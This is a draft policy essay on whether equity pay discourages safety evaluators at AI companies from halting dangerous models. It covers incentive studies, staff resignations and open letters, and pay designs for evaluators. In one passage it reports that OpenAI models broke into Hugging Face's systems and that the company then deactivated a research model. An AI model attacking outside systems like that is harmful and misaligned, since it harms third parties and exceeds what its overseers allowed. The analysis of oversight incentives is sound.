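This is an unfinished draft, and it measures what people say they would do about an imaginary fraud. The plank experiments showed that people's accounts of their own speaking up can be unreliable. Scheetz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in which people with shares they could sell freely were less willing to report fraud than people with restricted shares. Together, the two studies suggest that the terms of a stake matter as well as its size, though their results do not yet fit a simple rule.

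### Chief executives' options and product recalls

Wowak, Mannor and Wowak studied physical safety rather than accounts. They compared the pay of chief executives, not ordinary staff, with later product recalls at their companies, in two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates closely, according to Public Citizen. They calculated the share of each chief executive's total pay that came from options, averaged over two years.

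Companies that gave their chief executives a larger share of their pay in stock options were more likely to have a recall and had more recalls. Raising that share from 25 to 75 percent increased the probability of a recall by 35 percent, according to an article quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016). The link was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives, according to NC State's summary. Perhaps they care about the company for reasons other than this year's pay.

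The proposed mechanism is that stock options reward success without punishing failure. Gilroy (2015) explains in *Throwing caution to the wind* that boards grant them to make cautious executives bolder. An executive with the right to buy a share at $100 gains $50 if the price rises to $150, but is no worse off if it falls to $50 than if it falls to $90. This gives the executive a reason to rush a product whose dangers they would otherwise take time to check.

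The study can't prove that options caused the recalls, because a board that wants rapid growth may choose a bold chief executive, pay them in options and push products out quickly. Adam Wowak himself cautioned that options are not always to blame when a recall occurs, according to the Mendoza College of Business.

The mechanism also fits Anthropic's long-serving employees badly, because their options let them buy shares for far less than the market price. If the share price halved from its first-day close, the average gain on each option would fall from about $94 to about $46, or by slightly more than half. Options with such low exercise prices behave almost exactly like shares, so their owners have plenty to lose from a disaster. The mechanism applies better to someone whose options allow them to buy at today's price. It might also apply to an executive whose older options have become worthless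 after a fall in the market, since a gamble could make those options valuable again and a further fall would cost the executive nothing.

An employee deciding whether to halt a model is also in a different position from a chief executive. Executives set budgets and deadlines that shape safety work across a company for years, while a risk evaluator usually faces one decision about one model. The recall study is therefore more informative about the executives who would review a halt than about the employees who would order it.

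### Checkers who share in the result

*Incentives for dishonesty* (Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment closer to a risk evaluator's work. The researchers recruited internal auditors, who check other parts of their own company, at two conferences in Germany. The auditors had three minutes to find ten mistakes in a list of 30 sums, and each then reported another participant's score.

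The task had definite answers, so a wrong report was more likely to be a lie than a sincere misjudgement. All the auditors went through three stages with different pay. They earned money for individual results in one, competed against a fellow auditor in another, and shared in a team's result in the third. They reported scores 22 percent below the true ones on average when they competed, and about 16 percent too high when they shared the reward.

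Most reports were truthful, so a minority of auditors must account for the distortion. Balafoutas and colleagues deliberately changed the pay and watched the same people respond, so their experiment is better evidence of cause than the studies of fraud and recalls. Balafoutas and colleagues (2020) later obtained the same results with students.

When employees own equity, one person's favourable report benefits everyone who holds stock, which may make the report easier to excuse. Balafoutas and colleagues cite earlier work in which people lied more when they split the proceeds with a partner, even though each gained less from a lie. The partners could share the responsibility, and each could feel that the lie helped someone else. An employee who plays down a danger can similarly think that it helps colleagues who hope to buy a house with their equity.

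Many internal auditors are paid partly according to their company's performance. In a survey of 450 internal auditors in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, more than half had some variable pay, and in 43 percent of cases it depended mainly on the success of the whole firm. Another study that Balafoutas and colleagues cite found that pay based on company performance reduced internal auditors' objectivity, while pay based on their own performance did not.

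A dishonest minority matters less if any one evaluator can order a halt than if all of them must agree. An experiment by Gneezy and colleagues, also cited there, found that about a third of people always told the truth, 28 percent always did whatever paid best, and 23 percent lied only when the reward was high. If those proportions held among risk evaluators and each of three evaluators could order a halt alone, the chance that at least one of them always told the truth would be about 70 percent. If all three had to agree, the chance that all of them always told the truth would be only 4 percent.

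This calculation treats the evaluators as independent and covers only deliberate lies. Three truthful colleagues who own the same shares and work for the same manager might all underestimate a danger.

### Owners who confront their colleagues

There is also evidence that sharing in a company's success makes employees more willing to speak up. *Worker Responses to Shirking Under Shared Capitalism* (Freeman, Kruse and Blasi, 2008) examines what workers do when a colleague isn't working as hard as they should. It uses a national survey of Americans and a survey of workers at more than 300 sites in 14 companies that all offered some form of group reward, such as profit sharing or employee share ownership.

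Most workers said they could tell when a colleague was slacking. Many said they would talk to the person or report them to a supervisor, and many said they had done so before. Workers were most likely to act if they had group rewards, worked in smaller companies, or described relations between staff and management as good.

In theory, a shared reward should rarely prompt workers in a large company to correct a lazy colleague. A worker who owns one thousandth of the firm receives one thousandth of the benefit from doing so, but bears all of the awkwardness. Economists call this the 1/N problem. Freeman and colleagues suggest that a shared reward can overcome it when the company also has supportive policies. In their data, group rewards did more to make workers act where they also had employee involvement teams, training, varied tasks, light supervision and good fixed wages.

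The survey shows only a correlation, and it relies on self-reports. Companies where staff and management already get on well may be more inclined to share profits. Even so, the survey is a serious objection to any simple claim that equity keeps employees quiet. An engineer with shares has a reason to care whether a colleague skipped a security check, and may be more willing to speak up than one who earns only a salary.

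Shareholders gain when somebody confronts a lazy colleague, because the colleague costs every owner money. But a halt costs the owners money immediately, and repays them only if it prevents something worse. Equity should therefore make employees more willing to report a skipped test, which takes a day to run and could be very expensive to ignore, than to demand that the company stop training for six months because of a danger that nobody can yet demonstrate.

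## What employees with equity have done at AI companies

Studies of fraud, recalls and auditing can only suggest how employees of AI companies will behave when safety and their own wealth conflict. Since 2023 several employees have publicly acted on such conflicts, but usually by resigning or signing a letter.

### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors left.

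The employees had a lot of money at stake that week because Altman's dismissal put a pending tender offer in doubt. The offer, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, valued OpenAI at nearly $90 billion. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, most of the staff preferred to work at a conventional start-up, partly because its commercial prospects would make their equity worth millions of dollars. Threatening to leave also carried little risk for employees who cared mainly about their shares. The sale could go ahead if the threat worked, and Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone who wanted to follow Altman if it didn't.

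But an employee who owned nothing could also have had good reasons to sign. Many were loyal to Altman or wanted to stay with colleagues who were ready to leave. Many distrusted the directors, who had given them no detailed account of what Altman had done wrong. The letter accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee the company, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had backed the dismissal as a director. Anyone who hesitated could see hundreds of colleagues' names already on the list, which may have encouraged them to sign, much as other people's inaction discouraged people from acting in the bystander experiments.

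Comparing employees who had large stakes with employees who had small ones doesn't separate these explanations, because more than nine in ten people signed the letter and so the two groups could hardly have behaved differently. Equity may have been why so many people signed, or the letter might have attracted almost as many signatures without it.

The dispute was not about a halt either. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The revolt is relevant here mainly because the staff won so quickly. The directors had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, and OpenAI's independent directors held no equity, yet the board gave way in less than a week. A safety team that halted a model just before a tender offer, and could not explain its reasons to everyone, would have far less formal power than the board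 and might meet the same resistance.

### Giving up equity to speak or leave

Daniel Kokotajlo announced his resignation from OpenAI in April 2024, after two years on its governance and safety teams. He refused to sign the company's disputed exit agreement, which barred criticism of OpenAI, although refusing could cost him his vested equity. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, cites press estimates that he put $1.7 million to $2 million at risk. He said the equity was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, although he wrote at the time that he wasn't sure what he would want to say.

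Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity, though he could not have known he would when he refused to sign. The news site Vox published an investigation of the agreements on 17 May, and the next day Altman said that OpenAI would not cancel any former employee's vested equity.

AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed agreements like the one he refused, which also forbade them to mention that the agreements existed. Several hundred signatures against one famous refusal suggest that the threat worked. However, many of those who signed may have had no criticism to make, and other people may have refused without telling anyone.

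OpenAI's threat to take equity from particular people was aimed at what they said after they left, and it differed from the financial pressure a halt would create. OpenAI could end the threat by changing its contracts, as it then promised to do. If a halt lowered the share price, every shareholder would lose money, and no change to an exit agreement would prevent that.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism and to let staff report risks anonymously. All four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names. They may have feared for their equity, their jobs or their standing with colleagues, but the letter does not give their reasons. The only current employee who signed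 by name, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, still works there and leads a research team.

Platformer found the group's allegations thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories were still bound by confidentiality agreements, so they may have known more than they could say. Outsiders could not judge from the letter whether anyone at OpenAI should have halted work.

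Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew attention to researchers' fears of extinction, gave up equity that had not yet vested. He had worked there for four months, and his first shares would have vested after six, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. That would have been shortly before the company's listing. He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

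Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He could therefore benefit if his warning drove customers away from Anthropic, although the warning was about the whole industry and would presumably hurt OpenAI too. The OpenAI equity may also have made it easier for him to leave, since someone who is already well off can afford to quit a new job. Equity could thus make employees more independent once it has vested, even if it makes them more cautious before then.

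He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would lead it to do later. His resignation shows that he would give up money over a general fear about the industry. This is some evidence of how he might treat a halt, but resigning over such a fear is different from finding a fault in a particular model and deciding whether colleagues should stop work on it.

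### How leaving changed one employee's judgement

Coxon told Mills that Anthropic sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a team that built internal research infrastructure, and left at about the same time as Coxon. He makes a fuller version of Coxon's criticism in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), which he published on 26 November and updated on 1 December. He argues that the company's good intentions make it harder for its staff to judge their own work.

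According to Zarkesh, people at Anthropic believe that the company is more likely than its rivals to do good, which gives them an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and so to accept compromises on safety that would otherwise seem wrong. The argument is stronger the worse they think of their rivals, so the company has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. Zarkesh noticed the same incentive in himself. He had been proud of his work, and the thought that it might have made the world worse unsettled him. He writes, "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left."

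Zarkesh's account is first-hand testimony for part of the argument's fourth premise, that interests can change what employees sincerely believe. But the interest he describes is in thinking well of his own work, and he would have had it without any shares. If he kept his vested equity, as people who leave usually do, his judgement changed while much of his financial interest stayed the same. The people he talked to had certainly changed, since he spent the three months after leaving in hundreds of conversations with employees of other AI companies, people who work on AI safety, and journalists. His account fits the experiments in which agents' loyalty to a client distorted their private estimates and their pay had no clear effect.

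One reason to treat it cautiously is that someone who has resigned has an interest in believing he was right to, so his reasoning since then may be motivated too. The agents in those experiments also greatly underestimated their own bias, and Zarkesh could be just as wrong about how much each of money, pride and friendship contributed.

Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind. If he is right, paying staff in cash would not remove the most important obstacle to a halt. An employee who distrusts OpenAI may oppose a halt at Anthropic even after accepting that the model is dangerous. Zarkesh does credit Anthropic with decisions that slowed its model development, including its latest training delay and moving many researchers from improving models to safety work.

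### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Some worried employees asked for a slowdown without leaving. On 28 July 2026, soon after the news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, staff at the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By September, the statement had more than 1,300 signatories (Fortune, 2026).

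The signatories included senior leaders as well as junior staff. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The signatories said that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier of AI development, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They were especially concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control.

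They wanted a slowdown to be possible later, with the support of a third party, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause."

Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic could sign the statement without defying their employers, since both companies endorsed it, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names. Some may have worked at companies that had not endorsed the statement, but so many anonymous signatures suggest that many employees are wary of publicly taking a position on safety, even one that senior people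 at their companies have taken.

The Axios headline compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers would both rather slow down together than both carry on. Each still makes more money by carrying on, whether or not the other slows down, and one that slows down alone can lose customers to the other. Both therefore carry on unless somebody can make them both slow down.

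A rule that binds every company is also worth money to shareholders. In the earlier example, an employee with $5 million in shares would lose $250,000 if the whole industry paused and $1 million if only their company halted for a long time. Shareholders who expect their company to need a long halt at some point have a financial reason to want its rivals to stop too.

Signing a letter costs far less than either, because it only makes a pause slightly more likely. If all the signatures together raised the chance of an industry-wide pause by two percentage points, the expected cost to that employee would be $5,000, and their own signature would account for little of that. An employee who ordered a long halt at their own company would lose close to the full $1 million and cause similar losses for their colleagues.

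The letter is therefore weak evidence that its signatories would halt a model at their own company. It is better evidence that people with equity can see danger in what their industry is doing, since many signatories must own large stakes. But someone can believe that AI may need to slow down and still think their own company's current model is safe. Motivated reasoning could influence their judgment of that model, which is what matters for a halt, without changing their general belief about AI.

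### Pauses that executives ordered

Management did stop some work in the same months. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted a research model that had taken part in it, and restricted researchers' access, according to Nolan. This halted internal use of a model the company had never meant to release. Like the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in August and September, it shows that a company can stop work even when share ownership is widespread.

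These pauses followed security incidents, when a short stop can be in shareholders' interest. Executives who cared only about the public would also have had reason to order them, so the pauses are weak evidence of motive. Executives also did not choose every delay freely, because the government was intervening at the time. Nolan reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns about its capabilities.

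Anthropic's six-week delay in November, which Amodei called proactive, is harder to explain as a reaction to bad publicity. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei still thinks it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development as a whole, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A permanent stop would therefore require the company's leaders to give up their belief that AI can be built safely, which they have strong financial and personal reasons to hold.

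The delay did not visibly cost shareholders anything. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent at one point on the day of the announcement and closed up almost 16 percent, at $106.45. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German analysis of the stock, mentions several other reasons for the rise, including speculation about strong revenue in November and the shares' entry into global stock indices that day. Because the price rose, the executives' six-week delay in training does not show what they would do if a halt threatened a fifth of the company's value.

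Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost and sometimes does not, and that at other times it has little choice. Outsiders can check the pauses that Anthropic announces, but they cannot count how often somebody inside proposed a pause and the executives decided against it, which would be more useful for judging whether equity discourages pauses.

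### Resignation and silence

Most of what the public knows about worried employees comes from people who resign. Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'* names Joe Benton and Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind, and Caitlin Kalinowski of OpenAI among those who had recently left over safety concerns. With Coxon and Zarkesh, that makes four from Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees.

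The rest may have kept quiet in public for reasons other than equity. They may not be worried, may be raising concerns internally, or may think they can do more good by staying. Some are probably afraid of losing money, but a list of resignations cannot show how many, because people for whom the money was decisive would not be on it. Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their shares had vested, so the list may consist largely of people who could afford to leave.

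Their motives were often mixed. Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He also felt called to writing and wanted to take a degree in poetry, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. Robert O'Callahan, who left Google DeepMind in September 2026, thought AI was progressing too fast. He had also chosen his leaving date some time before, to fit a backpacking trip with friends.

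O'Callahan had worked on tools for designing chips, and he accepted that his departure would slow AI down very little because so many other people were working on it. A resignation rarely stops the work, because the company can usually find a replacement, and the company loses somebody who might have objected to the next model. If the most worried people are the most likely to leave, the employees who remain will on average be less inclined to use a right to halt work.

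*Why I left Google DeepMind* describes an employee's attempt, before resigning, to influence a deal to supply Google's AI to the Pentagon. During the negotiations, the employee wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, passed it to senior policy staff, but Google signed a deal that, by this account, did not restrict the use of its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The employee could take an objection to the chief executive but could not delay the deal while anyone considered it, and selling every Google share would not have changed that.

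In all of these episodes, the employees spoke, signed or left, and only executives stopped work on a model. That may partly reflect which events become public. Engineers often stop training runs that crash or produce strange results, and if a stop that began as troubleshooting turned out to matter for safety, it might be recorded only in an internal log. The water utility's repair crews stopped jobs in a similarly undramatic way.

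## Changing how safety staff are paid

A developer that worries about its employees' equity stakes could let them keep the power to halt work but change what they own. It could pay them in cash, swap their shares for something else, or promise to cover whatever a halt costs them.

### Cash instead of shares

Since 2024, people who work on AI safety have debated whether AI companies should pay their risk evaluators in cash. Much of the evaluators' pay is currently equity, so they could lose a great deal of money by raising the alarm about a model, as their job requires. Paying them the same total in cash would end this conflict of interest.

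No leading developer appears to have changed how it pays safety staff. Most of Anthropic's share units vest over four years of service and were also conditional on its stock market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Neither condition concerns safety. Anthropic pays a fixed annual fee to the chair of the trust that elects most of its directors, but from 2027 its outside directors will receive $325,000 a year in shares as well as $100,000 in cash, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

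Switching to cash pay also leaves evaluators with the shares they already own. On the assumptions used earlier, an evaluator with $5 million in vested shares would still lose $25,000 in a short pause and $1 million in a long halt. The company would also have to persuade its existing evaluators to sell their shares.

Anthropic could afford to pay its evaluators in cash instead of equity. An early objection was that start-ups pay in equity because they are short of cash, but Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing, not counting a separate private sale of shares, according to *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026). Suppose each evaluator earns $850,000 a year, two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash would cost about $57 million a year for 100 evaluators, compared with about $570 million for 1,000 researchers on the same pay.

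The larger cost falls on the evaluators if the share price rises. Shares worth $5 million at Anthropic's listing were worth about $1.56 million at the tender price in April. An evaluator who took cash instead of those shares in April would have missed a gain of more than $3.4 million, while colleagues who built models kept their shares. A company could pay evaluators a premium to compensate, but nobody knows in advance how large it should be. If the premium is too small, good researchers will prefer other jobs, and the company will have impartial evaluators who are worse at finding dangers.

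The same problem arises if a company leaves pay unchanged and expects safety staff to refuse their equity. A researcher can recognise the conflict of interest and still have good reasons to take the shares, such as financial security, raising children or giving to charity. Anthropic has also promised to match shares its staff have pledged to charity, three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. If a longer-serving evaluator had pledged $1 million in shares and sold them instead, a charity could lose $3 million in matching gifts, unless the company agreed to match cash too.

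### Whether colleagues would believe a warning that costs nothing

The strongest argument for letting evaluators keep their shares is that calling a halt then costs them money, which shows that they mean it. Executives may suspect an evaluator with nothing to lose of being overcautious, but will find it harder to dismiss one who has just given up part of their own wealth. On this view, removing the shares might produce more warnings but make each one easier to ignore.

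Coxon's resignation from Anthropic gives the objection some support. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* treated his lost equity as a sign of how serious his concerns were. But resigning costs a new recruit all of their unvested equity, whereas a short pause would cost the imaginary evaluator half a percent of their holding. The share price moves far more than that on an ordinary day, so accepting the loss would not prove much about anyone's sincerity.

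Supporters of cash pay reply that a process is faulty if its outcome depends on how loyal evaluators seem or how much they seem to sacrifice by giving a warning. In their view, an evaluator should estimate the danger as accurately as possible, and the company should act on the estimate, preferably by rules it set beforehand. Critics can accept this and still point out that companies do have faulty processes, and that a change in pay has to work within them.

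The disagreement is partly about how many releases evaluators would halt and how many of those halts the company would uphold. Suppose ten dangerous models come up for release. Evaluators with shares halt five, and the company upholds four of those halts because it knows the evaluators lose money by halting. Evaluators paid in cash halt eight, but colleagues discount their warnings and the company upholds only four. Whether cash is better or worse than shares then depends on whether the company upholds more or less than half of the halts by cash-paid evaluators. No study has measured either number at an AI company.

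Customers and regulators have more reason to trust an evaluator's approval of a model if the evaluator is paid in cash and gains nothing by giving it. Most evaluations presumably end in approval, so this benefit of cash pay would arise more often than the loss of credibility when an evaluator calls for a halt.

Paying evaluators separately could also distance them from their colleagues. Engineers who see evaluators as ordinary members of the company may accept an expensive decision from them out of loyalty, but resist the same decision from a group with its own contracts, especially if they already see safety staff as rivals. But loyalty can also distort an evaluator's judgement, and in the experiments by Moore and his co-authors it did so more clearly than pay did. Keeping evaluators close to their colleagues may therefore make their decisions more respected but less accurate.

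### Deciding who counts as an evaluator

A scheme that pays safety staff in cash instead of shares must specify whom it covers. The obvious candidates are the staff who test models for dangerous behaviour, but they may only report their findings to a manager, who decides what to do. If the scheme covered only the testers, the manager who weighs the danger against a release date would still hold shares.

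Extending the scheme to every technical and policy employee would mean more people without a financial stake were in a position to notice a problem, but it would cost far more and might drive away researchers who want equity. A narrow scheme makes it harder to move between jobs. An engineer who wanted to spend a year evaluating models might have to sell all their shares first, and perhaps miss a rise in the share price before returning to their old team.

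Many companies have not said clearly who makes these decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored AI developers' published safety policies, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 percent. A company would have to define that job before it could change how it pays the person who does it.

### Exchanging shares for a diversified fund

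Evaluators who don't want cash could exchange their shares for units in a fund that owns many companies. They would remain investors, and most financial advisers would approve of the exchange on financial grounds alone. *Most donors get risk wrong* criticises people with AI equity who intend to give to charity but keep their wealth in a single stock.

The amount such an evaluator would lose in a halt depends on what the fund owns. Suppose 2 percent of it is in their employer and 30 percent is in companies that depend on AI, including the employer. A long halt that cut the employer's shares by 20 percent would lower the fund by 0.4 percent. An evaluator with $5 million in the fund would lose $20,000, compared with $1 million if the same amount were all in the employer's shares. An industry-wide pause that cut every AI-dependent share by 5 percent would lower the fund by 1.5 percent, and the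 evaluator would lose $75,000.

An ordinary stock market fund may leave evaluators with a considerable financial interest in fast AI progress. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that AI stocks accounted for nearly three quarters of the gains in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in the months before Anthropic's listing in 2026. A fund that excluded technology companies would reduce this exposure, though a severe fall in AI shares could still hurt the rest of the market.

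Diversification shrinks the evaluator's possible gains as well as their losses. An evaluator with 2 percent of their money in the company loses one-fiftieth as much from a scandal or a halt as one with all of it there, so diversifying doesn't change which halts are in their financial interest. But a sense of duty, or concern for the people at risk, can more easily outweigh the smaller sums.

Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring, as Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. An earlier exchange would need an exception, and other investors might wonder why the people who know most about the models' dangers were giving up their shares first. The company could avoid raising that question by making the exchange automatic for everyone who takes the job.

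### Owning a share of the rivals

A company might instead give its evaluators shares in competing developers. This would remove their financial interest in beating those competitors. A long halt by one company is expensive for its shareholders mainly because competitors can get ahead in the meantime.

A basket of only rivals' shares would overcorrect. Suppose that when one developer halts, its rivals' shares rise by a quarter as much as its own fall. A long halt that cut the employer's shares by 20 percent would then raise its rivals' by 5 percent, and an evaluator with $5 million in the basket would gain $250,000. That evaluator would have a financial incentive to raise false alarms, and colleagues would have good reason to distrust them.

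Adding some of the employer's shares to a basket of rivals' shares can cancel the evaluator's gain from a halt. For example, a $5 million basket might hold $1 million in the employer and the rest in its rivals. If a long halt lowers the employer's shares by 20 percent and raises the rivals' by 5 percent, the evaluator loses $200,000 on the employer and gains $200,000 on the rivals. The same mixture works for a short pause if the rivals' percentage gain is still a quarter of the employer's percentage loss. But nobody knows the true ratio, and it probably differs from one halt to the next.

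No mix of developers' shares protects the evaluator from a pause that lowers the price of them all. If the whole industry paused and every share fell by 5 percent, the evaluator would lose $250,000, the same as if they held only their employer's shares. They would also still gain when the whole industry moved faster. AI shares can also fall together for reasons unrelated to safety. According to Faisal, Anthropic's stock fell 13 percent on its second day of trading, during a wider sell-off of AI companies.

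A basket of AI company shares would also be hard to assemble. OpenAI is still private, and Google and Meta earn much of their money from advertising, so their share prices would hardly move if another company halted work.

### Equity that pays only if AI turns out safe

Another idea is to keep the shares but attach a safety condition. An evaluator might forfeit their shares if a model they approved caused serious harm within five years. In a more ambitious version, the shares would pay out only if AI had safely brought enormous benefits to the world.

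The five-year condition would make evaluators more cautious. In the earlier example, a 1 percent chance of a scandal meant an expected loss of $20,000, too little to justify a short pause that cost $25,000. If the evaluator would lose all their shares in a scandal, the expected loss rises to $50,000 and the pause becomes the better choice. A short pause becomes financially worthwhile when the chance of a scandal exceeds 0.5 percent, down from 1.25 percent, and a long halt when it exceeds 20 percent, down from 50 percent.

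The condition gives an evaluator no extra financial reason to prevent a catastrophe that would destroy the company, which is where the possible harm is greatest. Ordinary shares would also become worthless in that case, so an evaluator would lose the same $5 million with or without the condition.

Anthropic's share units have already depended on an outside event, since employees could not receive most of them until the company listed. Anyone can check whether a company has listed, but people may disagree for years about whether a model caused some harm or whether its evaluator could have foreseen it. An evaluator who learned of an incident after a release would also have a $5 million incentive to call it minor, so someone else would have to investigate.

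Tying safety staff's pay to AI's benefits could even encourage haste. An evaluator in their fifties would be paid only after somebody declared that AI had gone well, so they might want the benefits to arrive while they could still enjoy the money.

Experience with profit caps suggests that shareholders may find ways around such terms. Some AI companies have capped investors' profits to weaken the incentive to put money before the public. Weiss (2026), in the Arizona State Law Journal, argues that these caps are often ineffective or easy to circumvent, because owners may have strategic aims or benefit indirectly. An evaluator with conditional shares could similarly borrow against them, or buy a contract that paid out if they lost them. Weiss also warns that unusual company structures may deter the talent needed to develop AI responsibly. Recruits might value conditional shares at very little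 and ask for more of them.

### Promising to cover the loss

A company could let evaluators keep ordinary shares and promise to repay any value the shares lose because of a halt they ordered. In the long halt, an evaluator with $5 million in shares would lose $1 million on paper and receive $1 million from the company. The Delaware City refinery's stop-work cards include a modest version of this promise: workers lose no pay for stopping work, even if there turns out to have been no hazard.

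AI companies already protect senior employees' equity against particular events in their contracts. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, would receive some of his unvested options early in certain circumstances if the company changed hands, a benefit worth about $134 million at the end of 2025. If the company dismissed him without cause, he would receive a year's salary and some additional equity. A similar clause could protect an evaluator dismissed after a halt.

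The loss is difficult to measure because a half-percent effect is hard to detect in a share price that can fall 13 percent in a day for unrelated reasons. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its training delay in November, so a promise to cover the actual fall in price would have paid nothing. The company could instead fix the amounts in advance, for example at half a percent of the evaluator's holding for any pause of up to six weeks. If the true effect were smaller than that, the evaluator would profit from halting.

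Even repaying evaluators exactly what a halt costs them would favour halts, because they would lose nothing by stopping but could still lose money in a scandal. An evaluator who thought only about money would therefore order a halt to remove even a tiny chance of a scandal. That bias may be acceptable as a way to offset other pressures to continue. But executives could say, with some justification, that the evaluator was protecting their own shares at everyone else's expense.

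The promise would probably cost the company little, since 100 evaluators with the same holding would receive a total of $100 million after a long halt. It would not compensate the thousands of colleagues whose shares also fell. Evaluators would also have to trust managers who had opposed the halt to pay promptly, which is a reason to have an outside institution hold the money.

### Deferral, clawback and the rules for banks

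Banks have a similar problem with the staff who check their traders' work. If a risk officer's bonus depends on a trading desk's profits, the officer has a reason to approve the desk's riskiest trades. *Title VII Prudential Supervision*, part of the European Union's directive on banks, requires banks to pay staff in control functions, such as risk management and compliance, for meeting the objectives of their own jobs, "independent of the performance of the business areas they control." A committee of the board, or the board itself in its supervisory role, directly oversees the pay of the senior officers in these functions.

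The principle would be stricter at Anthropic than at a bank. A bank may have dozens of businesses, so its shares only partly reflect the success of the desk that a risk officer checks. Nearly all of Anthropic's revenue comes from AI models, so its shares largely reflect the success of the models its evaluators control. Applying the principle properly would mean giving evaluators very few shares or none. A Google DeepMind evaluator could own Google shares with much less conflict of interest.

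The EU rules also make banks defer part of their staff's variable pay and pay part of it in shares or similar instruments. The European Banking Authority recommended exempting small, simple firms and people with low bonuses, according to Mondaq's *European Banking Authority publishes final guidelines on sound remuneration*. Deferral suits traders because a trade can look profitable for years before it fails. If it fails, the bank can cancel the deferred pay and use a clawback to recover money it has already paid.

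An AI company could hold back $500,000 of an evaluator's pay for five years and keep the money if the evaluator had carelessly approved a dangerous model. An evaluator who knowingly approved a model with a one in 20 chance of being exposed as dangerous would have an expected loss of $25,000, as much as a colleague with $5 million in shares would lose in a short pause. The company should hold the money in cash, because deferring pay in shares would lengthen the time during which a halt could cost the evaluator money.

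Like other penalties, a clawback cannot deter someone who sincerely believes the model is safe. It may also lead evaluators to protect themselves with paperwork, and it gives them a reason to play down problems that emerge after release. Perhaps more seriously, it lets the company threaten an evaluator's money, as OpenAI once did through its exit agreements. If executives could cancel the $500,000, an evaluator might fear losing it for halting a model as much as for approving one. A company that wanted clawbacks would do better to let people outside management decide when to use them.

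European rules also forbid bankers to hedge their pay, for instance by buying a contract that pays out when their deferred shares fall. Regulators want bankers to feel the losses from the risks they take. A diversified fund or a promise to cover losses would deliberately give an evaluator the kind of protection that this ban denies bankers. This is sensible because the evaluator's losses come from preventing excessive risk rather than taking it. It would not be sensible to give the same protection to an executive who can order a release.

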